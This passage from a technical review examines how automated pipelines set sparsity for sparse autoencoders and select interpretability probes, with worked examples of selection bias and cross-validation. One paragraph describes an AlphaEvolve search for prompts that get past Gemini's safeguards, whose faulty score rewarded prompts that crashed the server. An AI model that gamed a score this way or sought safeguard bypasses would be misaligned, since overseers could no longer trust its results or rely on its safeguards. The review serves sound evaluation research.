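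The same paper contains an adaptive rule that removes a constant without adding new ones. Karvonen's fine-tuning combines two measures of error: the usual reconstruction error and the change in the language model's predictions when the SAE's output replaces the original activation. Their ratio ranged from 50 to 1,000 depending on the model, the layer and whether activations were normalised, so a fixed weight would have needed retuning whenever these changed. Karvonen instead rescales the prediction error on every batch to equal the reconstruction error, and averages the two. Equal weighting is still a choice, but it is easy to describe and to apply to another model.

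Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation*, trained SAEs that represent a whole step of a model's written reasoning instead of a single token. Their rule averages sparsity over a window of training, then raises or lowers the coefficient by 1%, within fixed limits. It measures sparsity as the sum of the latents' activations, not the number of active latents, so SAEs compared at the same target can have quite different densities. For example, ten latents with an activation of 1 and a hundred with an activation of 0.1 both meet a target of 10. With the target set to 10, an SAE based on the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B had 29% of its latents active on average on a set of school mathematics problems, and one based on Llama-3.2-1B had 16%.

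Another way to build in a target is to write it into the loss. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) starts from a finished SAE, the teacher, and fine-tunes it with the penalty

S = (L0 / (ρ · teacher's L0) − 1)²

where ρ is the desired L0 as a fraction of the teacher's. The penalty is zero at the target and grows on both sides of it. But near the target it also becomes almost flat, while the reconstruction error usually still improves with every extra latent. Training therefore tends to settle slightly above the target, at the point where the two pressures balance, unless the penalty has a very large weight. A controller has no such built-in offset because it goes on changing the coefficient for as long as L0 is wrong. The fraction ρ needs calibration as well, and the densest JumpReLU teachers needed special treatment: no auxiliary loss and a longer run of 20,000 steps.

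All rules that adjust a coefficient rely on L0 falling when the coefficient rises, which doesn't always happen. In experiments on artificial data, *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) found that the largest L1 coefficient, 0.01, gave a denser SAE than 0.003 did. At 0.01, nearly half of all latents were active, each at reduced strength. If L0 were above its target in that range, a controller would raise the coefficient, which would raise L0 further, until the coefficient reached its upper limit.

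### A parallel from weight sparsity

Researchers who train networks with mostly zero weights have a similar problem. Aloradi, Roith and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Regularization for Sparsity Control in Bregman-Based Optimizers*, studied speaker recognition with two optimisers, LinBreg and AdaBreg, that drive weights to zero. The two could reach the same sparsity at coefficients that differed by a factor of 400. Aloradi and colleagues therefore compare the share of zero weights with a target every 50 steps, and multiply or divide the coefficient by

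1 + α · |target share − current share|

With α = 1, a gap of ten percentage points changes the coefficient by 10%. The rule reached targets from 75% to 99%, and the resulting networks recognised speakers about as well as, or better than, networks with hand-tuned coefficients.

Aloradi and colleagues used α = 1 everywhere except for AdaBreg on the ResNet34 network, where they still needed a lower value, 0.25. Even then, with a sparsity target of 95%, sparsity swung by more than their tolerance of one percentage point in the middle of training. They acknowledge that they have no theory of when such oscillations die out.

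With a target of 99% sparsity, the same combination nearly collapsed the network. AdaBreg kept the final classifier comparatively dense and left the other layers almost empty, and researchers could not detect this from the sparsity figure. Doubling the coefficient for the classifier fixed the problem. An SAE's L0 is also a single average, so it can be on target while some latents activate too often and others too rarely.

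Aloradi and colleagues reduce the step size once sparsity is within half a percentage point of the target, to prevent oscillation. However, their printed formula multiplies α by a constant that they set to 10, which would make the steps larger and amplify oscillation instead of damping it. They presumably divide by the constant, but anyone who reimplements the rule from the formula has to notice the discrepancy to reproduce the method.

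### Counting the constants

The SynthSAEBench controller replaces the one number a researcher previously had to choose, the sparsity coefficient, with nine, or ten for L1 SAEs. The nine are a target L0, a starting coefficient, and seven constants: two averaging weights, the reduced gain, the maximum step, the scale inside tanh, and the two limits on m. L1 SAEs also need a warm-up length.

| Rule | What it holds steady | Settings besides the target |
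|---|---|---|
| Karvonen | L0 | 2: step size, starting coefficient |
| Yang and colleagues | Sum of activations | 5: step size, window, two limits, starting coefficient |
| Aloradi and colleagues | Share of zero weights | 6: interval, α, damping threshold, two damping factors, starting coefficient |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | L0 | 8, or 9 with a warm-up |

The number of constants overstates how much tuning users must do. A researcher who sweeps over coefficients has to choose again for every model, layer, dictionary size and target L0, after looking at the results. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso kept the same seven constants for two kinds of SAE and for L0 targets from 15 to 45. If constants carry over like this, people tune them once and later users make fewer decisions. The initial tuning is hidden, as it is in self-tuning optimisers, but it threatens a comparison much less than picking a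 coefficient by eye for each run.

Some constants depend on the setting in less obvious ways. The controller can change the coefficient by at most 0.03% per batch, so how far it can move the coefficient over a given number of activations depends on the batch size. With batches of 4,096 instead of 1,024, the same 200 million activations would give about 49,000 steps, and doubling the coefficient at the maximum rate would take almost 5% of the run instead of just over 1%.

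The starting coefficient matters too, because m can change it by a factor of at most 100 in either direction. Bloom used a coefficient of 0.00008 and Templeton and colleagues used 5, which is 62,500 times larger. A controller that started from one of these would still be off by a factor of at least 625 if it needed to reach the other. Normalising the activations would remove much of this difference, but the script would then have to specify the normalisation as well.

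### Comparisons at the same L0

In return, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso got a cleaner comparison. They trained five SAE variants at L0 values between 15 and 45, with five seeds at each. They no longer had to compare JumpReLU SAEs at whatever L0 the coefficient happened to produce, the flaw Bussmann and colleagues had identified in the original JumpReLU evaluation.

Because the true features are known, the benchmark can measure how well each latent detects the feature it matches best. It uses the F1 score, which is high only if the latent activates on most inputs that contain the feature and on few others. Matryoshka SAEs did best, with a peak F1 of about 0.88, despite poor reconstruction. Matching pursuit SAEs, which pick their latents one at a time, had the best reconstruction but poor F1 scores. JumpReLU and BatchTopK were nearly tied at L0 values of 20 and 25. Supervised probes trained on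 the same activations had an average F1 of 0.974, well above any SAE. Differences between seeds were mostly too small to see on the plots, whereas SAE benchmarks on real language models are much noisier.

The SAEs were matched on L0 but differed in tuning and auxiliary loss. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tuned some JumpReLU settings for the synthetic data, settling on a starting threshold of 1.0 and a bandwidth of 1.0. That bandwidth is a thousand times the 0.001 that Rajamanoharan and colleagues had chosen for their own data. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also designed a new auxiliary loss for Matryoshka SAEs, which reduced the number of dead latents, especially at low L0. BatchTopK SAEs used the standard auxiliary loss, and L1 SAEs used none.

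These adjustments were reasonable, since a bandwidth suited to activations on another scale would have unfairly handicapped JumpReLU. But they affect which conclusions the results support. The large gap in reconstruction between matching pursuit and Matryoshka SAEs fits what others have found on language models and is unlikely to come from tuning. The near tie between JumpReLU and BatchTopK is less reliable, because a few more hours of tuning either one could plausibly break it.

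### An SAE at the wrong L0

A controller still needs a target L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, argue that there is a correct value and that most published SAEs have an L0 below it. Many other papers treat the choice as a matter of taste and only plot reconstruction against sparsity.

Their main evidence comes from a toy model with 50 known, orthogonal features. Some features tend to occur together, others tend to exclude each other, and on average 11 are active at once. The researchers trained BatchTopK SAEs with 50 latents on this data. With L0 set to 11, the SAE learned every feature correctly. At 18, it mixed some features together but still got many right. At 5, every latent was wrong to some degree, and the latents for common features had the largest errors.

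The SAE trained at an L0 of 5 had a reconstruction error of 2.73. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also built an SAE by hand from the true features and restricted it to the same L0, and its error was 4.88. The wrong features therefore gave a much lower training loss than the true ones, so poor optimisation alone does not explain why the SAE learned them.

A smaller example from their proof shows why. Suppose feature A occurs alone on 40% of inputs, A and B occur together on another 40%, and neither occurs on the rest. All activations have strength 1, and only one latent may be active at a time. A correct latent for A reconstructs A perfectly but misses B entirely whenever both occur. A latent that points towards a mix of 0.6 A and 0.4 B makes a small error in both cases.

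| Input | Probability | Error with correct latent | Error with mixed latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 0.4 | 0 | 0.308 |
| A and B | 0.4 | 1 | 0.077 |
| Neither | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.4 | 0.154 |

Mixing cuts the average error by more than half. If two features tend to exclude each other, the latent for one picks up a negative amount of the other. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a bit of "not Harry Potter". In a toy model with five features and a true L0 of 2, they initialised an SAE at the correct solution and trained it at an L0 of 1.8, and the latents still drifted into mixtures.

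They also prove more generally that, for simplified TopK SAEs, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error if some inputs contain more than k active features. Real inputs differ in how many features they contain, so even when k equals the average, some inputs will exceed it and some pressure to mix features will remain. BatchTopK, which they used in the toy experiments, can give those inputs more latents. *SoftSAE* (2026) learns how many latents to use for each input, but it needs extra computation and a delicate transition from soft to hard selection during training.

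The toy model also weakens the case for comparing SAEs by reconstruction, even at exactly matched L0. If the shared L0 is too low, the variant that mixes features most effectively reconstructs best, and a method that recovered the true features would score worse. A controller makes the comparison more precise but does not fix this problem.

### Starting too low

An adaptive rule changes L0 during training, so it matters whether an SAE can recover from a period at the wrong value. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this in the toy model, whose true L0 is 11. They started training at an L0 of either 20 or 2, moved it steadily to 11 over the first 25,000 steps, and held it there for the last 5,000. The SAE that started at 20 learned the correct features, but the one that started at 2 still had many wrong features at the end, despite having the correct L0 by then.

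*k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013) describes a recipe that also increases sparsity during training, but for a different reason. If training on images of handwritten digits starts at k = 15, the same few units are active on every input in the first passes through the data, and the others never learn. The recipe therefore starts at k = 100, lowers it linearly to 15 over the first half of training, and leaves it there for the second half.

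A controller that lets L0 run too high for a while therefore does little damage, but one that lets it fall too low can harm the SAE permanently. The SynthSAEBench controller and the simpler rules still treat both errors alike. A cautious script would start with a weak penalty and approach the target from above, as the warm-up for L1 SAEs already does. The harm from a short dip below the correct L0 is less clear, because the SAE that started at an L0 of 2 spent most of its training below that value.

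### Detecting a bad L0

Nobody knows the true L0 of a real language model, so an automatic rule needs a substitute that it can measure. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose decoder pairwise cosine similarity. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors: it is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The measure takes the directions of all h latents, computes the cosine similarity for every pair, drops the minus signs and averages:

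c = average of |cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)| over all h(h − 1)/2 pairs

An SAE with 32,768 latents has about 537 million such pairs.

The reasoning is that mixing features makes latents resemble one another. If two latents each represent a separate feature, and the features are at right angles, the latents' similarity is zero. If both latents also contain a third feature with a weight of 0.3, their similarity rises to 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Many such small overlaps raise the average, so the best L0 should be where c is lowest.

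In the toy model, c was lowest at an L0 of 11, the correct value. The minimum stayed roughly in place when the researchers put the 50 features into 40 dimensions, where the features could not all be at right angles. With only 25 latents for the 50 features, the minimum moved to about 7.6, which is the average number of active features among the 25 most common. A suitable L0 thus depends on the size of the dictionary. If a fixed recipe compares small and large SAEs at the same L0, that L0 may be near the best value for one and far from it for the other.

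Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on two small language models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. They compared c with the results of more than 100 probing tasks, in which a probe may use only a few latents. For Llama, c had a clear minimum. For layer 5 of Gemma, c rose sharply at low L0 but was almost flat over a long range above that, with its minimum somewhere in the flat range. In both models, probing worked best at an L0 of around 200, near the bend in the curve below which c rises sharply.

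Most of the open SAEs they found on Neuronpedia, a public collection, had an L0 below 100. That would be much too low for layer 12 of Gemma, where they estimate a correct L0 of 200 to 250. The default k of 100 in SAELens would also be too low there, though it might not be for a smaller model or dictionary.

The agreement between c and the probing results is encouraging because the two measure quite different things, but it is approximate. On Gemma, the useful point was a bend in the curve rather than its minimum. Two people could place the bend differently, so a script would need an exact definition of it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend c mainly for ruling out values that are clearly too low, alongside other tests where those exist. They see the strongest case for it in SAEs trained on biology or chemistry models, for which there may be no labelled tests.

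An SAE may also have no single correct L0. On layer 12 of Gemma, some latents seemed cleaner and others more mixed at an L0 of 750 than at 200. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that a single L0 can be too high for some latents and too low for others.

### Searching for L0 during training

Finding the lowest c by hand means training a separate SAE at each L0. To avoid this, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tried a search within a single run. It starts with a high L0, because of the damage that a low one can do, and repeats the following every 100 training steps:

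1. It averages c over the last ten steps to reduce noise.
2. It divides the change in c since the last check by the last change in L0. This gives an estimate of the slope, which is positive if c falls as L0 falls.
3. It shifts the slope by a tenth of its own size, which should nudge L0 downwards where the curve is nearly flat.
4. It passes the result to Adam, a standard optimiser, which changes L0 as if it were one of the SAE's weights.

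For example, suppose L0 fell from 300 to 298 and c fell from 0.01500 to 0.01498. The slope is −0.00002 / −2 = 0.00001, which is positive, so the search continues downwards. If c had risen to 0.01502 instead, the slope would be negative and the search would reverse direction.

The third step has a problem like the one in Aloradi and colleagues' damping formula. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso subtract the shift from the slope, but Adam moves against the slope, so L0 falls more slowly and rises more quickly, the opposite of what they describe. Their code may use a different sign convention, but a search built from the printed equations would be biased slightly toward higher L0.

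The search worked very well in toy models but needed a lot of tuning on real language models, which the researchers say limits its usefulness. They say the starting L0, the size of the shift, Adam's learning rate, and the smallest and largest permitted change in L0 all have a big effect. The checking interval, the averaging window and two limits on the slope bring the total to nine settings, not counting Adam's own defaults.

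Two properties of c make the search difficult. First, c takes many steps to respond to a change in L0, so the slope at each check partly reflects earlier changes. Second, c is nearly flat just above the correct L0, where a signal would be most useful, but steep just below it. A search that goes slightly too low has therefore already entered the range where the SAE may suffer lasting damage. A researcher who tunes nine settings until the final L0 looks plausible is still choosing L0, but in a way that is harder for readers to see.

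### JumpReLU's plateau

JumpReLU SAEs may offer an easier way to reach the correct L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained them on the toy model with Anthropic's recipe and a range of fixed sparsity coefficients. L0 stayed close to the correct value of 11 over a wide range of coefficients, rather than falling steadily as the coefficient rose.

If this holds for real models, it solves much of the problem without a controller. A researcher could pick any coefficient on the plateau and get nearly the same L0. Making a result insensitive to a setting is better than automating the setting, because it leaves no tuning to do or conceal. The recipe still has constants of its own, such as the bandwidth.

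The evidence from language models is indirect. On layer 12 of Gemma, JumpReLU SAEs did much better than BatchTopK SAEs on probing tasks at high L0, and their c rose much less. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso think this is because each JumpReLU latent learns its own threshold, so it can stay near a suitable activity level even when the overall L0 is too high. At low L0, both kinds did equally badly, so JumpReLU SAEs can still perform badly if the sparsity coefficient is too large.

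A controller could also push L0 past the plateau even when the plateau is the one sign that the target is wrong. Suppose that SAEs naturally settle at an L0 of 200 and somebody sets the target to 50. L0 hardly responds at first, so the controller keeps raising the coefficient across the entire plateau. By the time L0 clearly falls, the coefficient may be far above the value at which the fall began, and L0 may drop quickly.

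### The same wrong features every time

Reproducible output is not evidence that L0 is correct. In the toy model, holding L0 at 5 would strongly favor mixed features on every run, because they cut the error from 4.88 to 2.73. Runs with different seeds could agree closely and all be wrong. A hands-off pipeline with a precise controller can reliably reproduce the same wrong features while its users see a stable L0, good reconstruction and consistent latents.

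Adjusting sparsity may not be enough to make an SAE recover the true features. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* reports 200 SAE runs on artificial data with 256 known features, using success criteria recorded before the experiment. No run recovered all the features at any sparsity penalty. In the main series, an average of only 23 features had a closely matching latent at the best penalty coefficient, 0.003. At a coefficient of 0.001, doubling the dictionary from 256 to 512 latents raised the typical cosine similarity between a feature and its best-matching latent from 0.57 to 0.71, a larger gain than any change of penalty produced. A sparsity controller could not have made this improvement, because it does not change the dictionary size.

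## Automated fitting and selection of probes

Probe training is easier to automate than SAE training because probes are trained on labeled data. A script can score every candidate on held-out examples, so it doesn't need an indirect signal such as decoder similarity. But picking the highest-scoring probe still inflates its score, and the researcher makes many choices before the script runs.

### From labelled data to the final test

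| Step | What the script does | What its author decided earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled data | Loads the examples | Which examples to collect and whose labels to trust |
| Split | Assigns examples to training, validation and test sets | Proportions, and which examples must stay together |
| Layer and token | Tries the permitted layers and positions | Which ones to permit |
| Pooling over tokens | Tries the permitted methods | The list of methods |
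| Regularisation | Picks a strength by cross-validation | Range of strengths, number of folds, score to maximise |
| Decision threshold | Finds the cheapest cut-off on validation data | The cost of each kind of error |
| Final test | Scores the chosen probe once | Test data and metric |

Automating the fitting of probes does not remove faults in the data. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found problems in two of their 113 datasets. One contained human and AI writing. The AI texts tended to end in a full stop and the human texts in a space, so a probe on the last token could do well by detecting only that difference. The other was a well-known set of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels in a sample of 1,000.

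The split between training and evaluation data can leak information if similar examples end up on both sides. Kramár and colleagues built long prompts by inserting short cyberattack requests into large amounts of code. Of 2,147 such prompts, 1,711 matched requests in the training data, so the group excluded them from the evaluation. An ordinary random split would not have removed this overlap. Rescaling can also leak a little information if the script computes averages over all the data, so *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) rescales separately within each training portion.

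The next three choices are often made in a single search. Cross-validation divides the training examples into, say, five folds, trains on four, scores on the fifth, and repeats until every fold has been scored once. *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (2026) uses cross-validation to choose among layers, four pooling methods and three regularisation strengths, then tests the best combination on 152 separate examples. For a model with 32 layers, such a search would have 384 candidates.

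Authors can also choose the layer by a written rule. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) takes the earliest layer with the highest cross-validated score, using only training data and a simple probe that needs no iterative training. Others take the layer from earlier work. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) uses layer 15 of a Llama model because it had transferred best between domains in someone else's analysis. If that analysis included any of the same test domains, the choice of layer depends on test data, and readers could not tell this from the new script.

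The threshold depends on a value judgement. Kramár and colleagues' script minimises a weighted average of error rates, in which false alarms on ordinary traffic have a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on harmless security questions 2. They raised the weight for missed attacks from 1 after seeing that the probes missed too many, and they report results for both weights. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they prompted to classify the requests directly, gave the same answers in both cases but came eighth with the old weight and first with the new one.

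### A single best fit

The fitting itself leaves little freedom, because the problem is convex. Logistic regression with a squared penalty minimises

average prediction loss + λ‖w‖²

For any λ above zero and any fixed dataset that contains both classes, the penalized loss has exactly one minimum. The penalty matters because probes often have far more inputs than examples. The probe in *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) has 8,192 inputs and 100 examples, so it can fit the training labels perfectly even if they are meaningless. Without a penalty, the loss would keep falling as the weights grew, and the result would depend on when training stopped.

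Even when a probe has a single best fit, training can stop before reaching it. Kramár and colleagues trained a linear probe on public datasets with settings they had tuned for much larger probes. Its median AUC was 0.81, compared with 0.94 for the logistic regression of Kantamneni and colleagues. (AUC is the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) Kramár and colleagues attribute the gap to the training settings. This is plausible because, with a learning rate of 0.0001 and 1,000 steps, their optimiser could move each weight by only about 0.1. Different pooling may also have contributed. Using the same training settings for every probe would thus have made linear probes look much worse than they are.

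### The best of twenty

Suppose a script compares probes trained with 20 combinations of layer and settings. All 20 have a true AUC of 0.900, and their validation scores have independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The highest of 20 such scores is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the selected probe's validation AUC will average about 0.919. Its AUC on an untouched test set will average 0.900, because the noise that raised its validation score doesn't affect its test score.

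The bias grows slowly with the number of candidates, from 0.012 for five to 0.025 for a hundred. Overlapping errors reduce it, and with 20 candidates a noise correlation of 0.75 halves it to about 0.009. An untouched test set removes the bias in every case, but only if nobody changes anything in response to the test score.

When data are too scarce for a separate test set, nested cross-validation does the same job:

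1. The script divides the data into outer folds and sets one aside.
2. It runs the whole selection on the remaining folds, with a second, inner cross-validation.
3. It trains the winner on those folds and scores it once on the fold it set aside.
4. It repeats this for every outer fold and averages the scores.

The number of fits in nested cross-validation is the number of outer folds times inner folds times candidates. With five outer folds, five inner folds and 20 candidates, the search takes 500 fits, which require little compute for logistic regression on stored activations. *RobustModelMaker* (2026) cites evidence that ordinary cross-validation inflates scores most with only a few hundred examples, a common size for probe datasets.

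The resulting score evaluates the whole selection procedure rather than one particular probe. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) ran the selection on 50 outer splits. It selected layer 30 in 16 splits, layer 29 in 13 and layer 33 in 8, while the AUC held steady at 0.881. The evidence that the model's activations predict correct code is therefore much stronger than the evidence that any one layer is best.

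### How large the bias is in practice

Researchers have measured very different amounts of selection bias. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) probed models of brain recordings in 36 settings. Choosing the layer on test data instead of validation data raised the best score by 0.034 on average and by as much as 0.191. In nine settings, an intermediate layer appeared to beat the model's output only because of this choice. For language models, *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) found a bias of between 0.001 and 0.019 per task when choosing among 12 layers. *LLMs Encode Relevance as a Layer-Wise Cross-Lingual Signal* (2026) likewise found that layers chosen on validation data were usually close to the best layer in hindsight.

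*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports no score inflation, with differences of +0.005 and −0.026 between ordinary and nested cross-validation. However, its ordinary cross-validation used a fixed setting rather than the best of several, so the comparison gives little evidence of how much picking the top score inflates results.

Researchers can also select among random seeds. Kramár and colleagues trained each of their probe designs with 100 seeds and kept the one with the lowest validation loss. This lowered the test loss by 0.008 on average compared with the median seed. For one design, the chosen seed had a test loss of 0.045, while the lowest test loss among the 100 seeds was 0.022. Choosing the seed on test data would have about halved the reported loss for that design without improving the method.

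Sometimes a researcher can avoid choosing a layer. *Shared Doubt* (2026) trains probes on a learned mixture of all layers to estimate whether a model's answer is right. The learned weights varied more between seeds than between training languages, and weighting every layer equally worked about as well. Equal weights need no search, so they create no selection bias.

### Adding one method to the toolkit

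Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether SAEs help people build better probes. To avoid favoring datasets where SAEs help, they fixed a selection rule and applied it to all 113 datasets, which range from news topics to whether a sentence mentions a living room.

The ordinary toolkit had five methods: logistic regression, logistic regression on a compressed version of the activations, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks. Each had ten hyperparameter settings. An SAE probe instead takes the k latents whose average activation differs most between the two classes, and fits a logistic regression to them. The script chose settings by a method that depended on the amount of data:

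| Training examples | How the script chose settings |
|---|---|
| Up to 3 | Score on the training data |
| 4 to 12 | Cross-validation, leaving out two examples at a time |
| 13 to 128 | Six-fold cross-validation |
| More than 128 | One split, 80% for training and 20% for validation |

For each dataset, the script then picked the method with the best validation AUC and recorded its test AUC. It did this once with the ordinary toolkit and once with SAE probes added. The measure of interest is

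gain = test AUC with the enlarged toolkit − test AUC with the ordinary toolkit

Kantamneni and colleagues call this the "quiver of arrows". The gain from adding a method can be negative, since the method may do well on validation data and then do worse on the test. If a researcher instead took the better test score for each dataset, the gain could never be negative. Two equally good methods with independent test noise of 0.01 would then show an average gain of 0.0056 by chance alone. Over 113 datasets, that would be about seven standard errors above zero and would look like a solid finding.

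With plenty of balanced data, the script picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. SAE probes also didn't improve average performance when training data were scarce (from 2 to 1,024 examples) or when one class made up between 5% and 95% of the examples. The results on a second model were similar.

The rule covers only the choice among methods in the toolkit, so the researchers still had to decide which methods to include. In another experiment, on 60 of the datasets, they let SAE probes use every token in the prompt instead of only the last. The share of datasets on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. When they added a probe that could also use every token to the ordinary methods, the share fell to 8.7%. Without that stronger baseline, they could have reported a ninefold improvement even if the script was fully automatic.

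Some of their other choices favoured the ordinary methods, and others favoured SAE probes. They used layer 20 because the ordinary methods did best there. They chose the SAEs and k partly by average test scores, which they acknowledge as a slight leak and which should favour SAE probes. When methods tied on validation data, as often happened with very few examples, the script picked an SAE probe. These choices probably don't hide a large benefit from SAE probes, which also did worse on average in direct comparisons without the selection rule.

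### The earlier debate about probe capacity

An accurate probe may have learned the task instead of reading the answer from the model. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested for this with labels the model could not have learned. They assigned each word a random part of speech, so that "cat" might always count as a verb, and trained a second probe to predict these tags. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the random tags.

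On the first layer of ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe and a small neural network had almost the same accuracy on real parts of speech, but the network was much better at memorising random ones:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

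The choice of measure also changed which layer looked better. With a linear probe, the first layer had higher accuracy than the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word itself, which helps a probe guess its part of speech. They picked the more selective settings by hand. A script would need a rule for how much accuracy to give up for selectivity.

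Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, tried to make this tuning unnecessary. They measured how many bits are needed to send all the labels to someone who already has the activations. Each label takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the probe assigned to it, so a label predicted at p = 0.9 takes 0.15 bits and one predicted at p = 0.5 takes 1 bit. In their online version, a script trains a probe on the first 0.1% of the data, uses it to encode the next 0.1%, then repeatedly retrains on all the data so far and encodes the next block. The total is low only if the probe learns the pattern from few examples.

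At ELMo's lowest layer, the probe predicted the random tags more accurately than the real ones (96.3% against 93.7%), but their description length was much longer (302,000 bits against 173,000). Voita and Titov repeated the comparison with ten probe sizes. Accuracy was higher on the random task for eight of them, while description length was shorter for the real task in all ten. The ranking of the upper two layers by accuracy also changed with the seed, but their ranking by description length did not.

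This is good evidence that description length depends less on probe size. But the ten settings differed only in the number and width of hidden layers, so it's less clear how much description length depends on the learning rate or the data block sizes, which are still part of the pipeline.

Researchers still use both ideas, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) includes description-length probes. Control tasks have drawn criticism. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that a model's representations can't help with random labels. The method it tested scored 74% on random tags, which would make it the least selective of the methods compared, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite.

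Newer controls are more specific to the task. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which states from a model's written reasoning help the model recover an answer. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. One control therefore shuffles the labels only among states at the same position, and all 50 main probes outperform it.

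*From Behavior to Mechanism* uses shuffled labels much as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses randomised networks. It reruns the entire procedure, including the choice of penalty, on 200 sets of shuffled labels per layer, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/201, or about 0.005.

### AlphaEvolve and the Gemini probes

Kramár and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to search for new probe designs, starting from an attention probe and testing about 2,500 variants. The search allowed any probe a language model could write. They trained each design on short prompts and scored it by the largest of several weighted error rates. False alarms on ordinary traffic had a weight of 200 and missed attacks a weight of 4, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1% counted as much as missing 5% of attacks.

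AlphaEvolve rediscovered the hard maximum that Kramár and colleagues had found, and later added gates, extra penalties and a minimum over tokens. By the search's own measure, it closed about half the gap between the attention probe and a perfect one. The improvement was smaller in the final comparison, which used different weights and retrained probes. There, the test error fell from 3.53% to 2.53%. Kramár and colleagues think some of the early progress came from lucky seeds, and they later averaged over several. AlphaEvolve's best design performed about as well as their own, and their selected probe beat AlphaEvolve's 51% of the time when they resampled the seeds.

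According to the paper's appendix, the search used some long-prompt data otherwise reserved for evaluation, so it was not fully separate from the final tests. This matters because handling long prompts is the new design's main advantage. In the final comparison, the original attention probe missed 88% of attacks in long prompts, and AlphaEvolve's design missed 5%. The paper also gives conflicting accounts of the score used in the search. The main text says that it left out false alarms on long prompts, but the appendix gives them a weight of 40.

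Kramár and colleagues argue that the leak did little harm, since the AlphaEvolve design also did well on another model and public datasets. But it was only about as good there as the attention probe it started from, and those datasets don't test very long prompts. Their hand-designed probe is better evidence, since it missed 3% of the long-prompt attacks without AlphaEvolve's help. However, its designers were responding to the attention probe's known problems with long inputs. Testing both designs on new long prompts would show how much their results depend on choices influenced by the test data.

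People also intervened between searches. Kramár and colleagues describe running a small search, checking held-out results, fixing the set-up and running a larger one. In a separate search for prompts that get past Gemini's safeguards, the scoring code counted a missing response as a success, so AlphaEvolve produced prompts long enough to crash the server. The group had to change the score. Their finished search ran without human decisions, but its scoring code reflected what they had learned from earlier runs.

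### Validation data that differ from the test

All these selection rules depend on validation data resembling the data the probe will run on. When the two differ, a script can make the wrong choice every time. The attention probe had the highest median AUC of all the designs on the public datasets, where training and test data were alike, but several other designs beat it on the Gemini tests, which included longer prompts and new kinds of attack.

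The best layer to probe can also change with the data. *Layer by layer, module by module* (2026) found that the more new images differed from an image model's training data, the worse its final layers did relative to its intermediate ones. A script that chose a layer using familiar images might therefore pick one too late in the network for unfamiliar ones.

*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) trained probes on medical questions in textbook language and tested them on other styles, such as patients' wording. It compared three rules for choosing a layer: the best layer for each style, one layer for all styles, and the best layer for textbook language alone. The first two need labelled examples in every style, which people deploying a probe may not have. The measured drop in performance from changing style depended on the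 rule, but under all three it was much smaller than the drop from moving to a different collection of questions.

Kantamneni and colleagues dropped their automatic selection when they tested probes on altered data, because they could no longer use validation scores to identify the best method. They instead compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, which generalised better. One SAE latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 in French translations. Cross-validation on the English sentences could not have revealed this drop.

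## What AutoML and self-tuning optimisers have shown

Researchers were automating the design and tuning of ordinary neural networks, such as image classifiers and translation models, before they began automating interpretability tools. They have also checked how much human judgement this automation removed. The same question applies to probes and sparse autoencoders.

### Random search against architecture search

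Neural architecture search automates the choice of a network's layout, meaning which operations it contains and how they connect. The first methods trained every candidate in full and needed thousands of GPU-days (one GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day). In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, Li and Talwalkar (2019) treated the layout as another hyperparameter and tried a much simpler method, random search with early stopping. The script draws layouts at random and trains each for one pass through the data. It then trains the best quarter four times as long, and repeats this until the remaining layouts have had up to 300 passes. Starting from 256 layouts, it would need at most 1,280 passes to find one worth training for 256 passes, whereas training all of them that long would take over 65,000.

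Li and Talwalkar tested the method on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of words a language model's prediction is spread across, so lower is better.

| Method | First result | Repeat |
|---|---|---|
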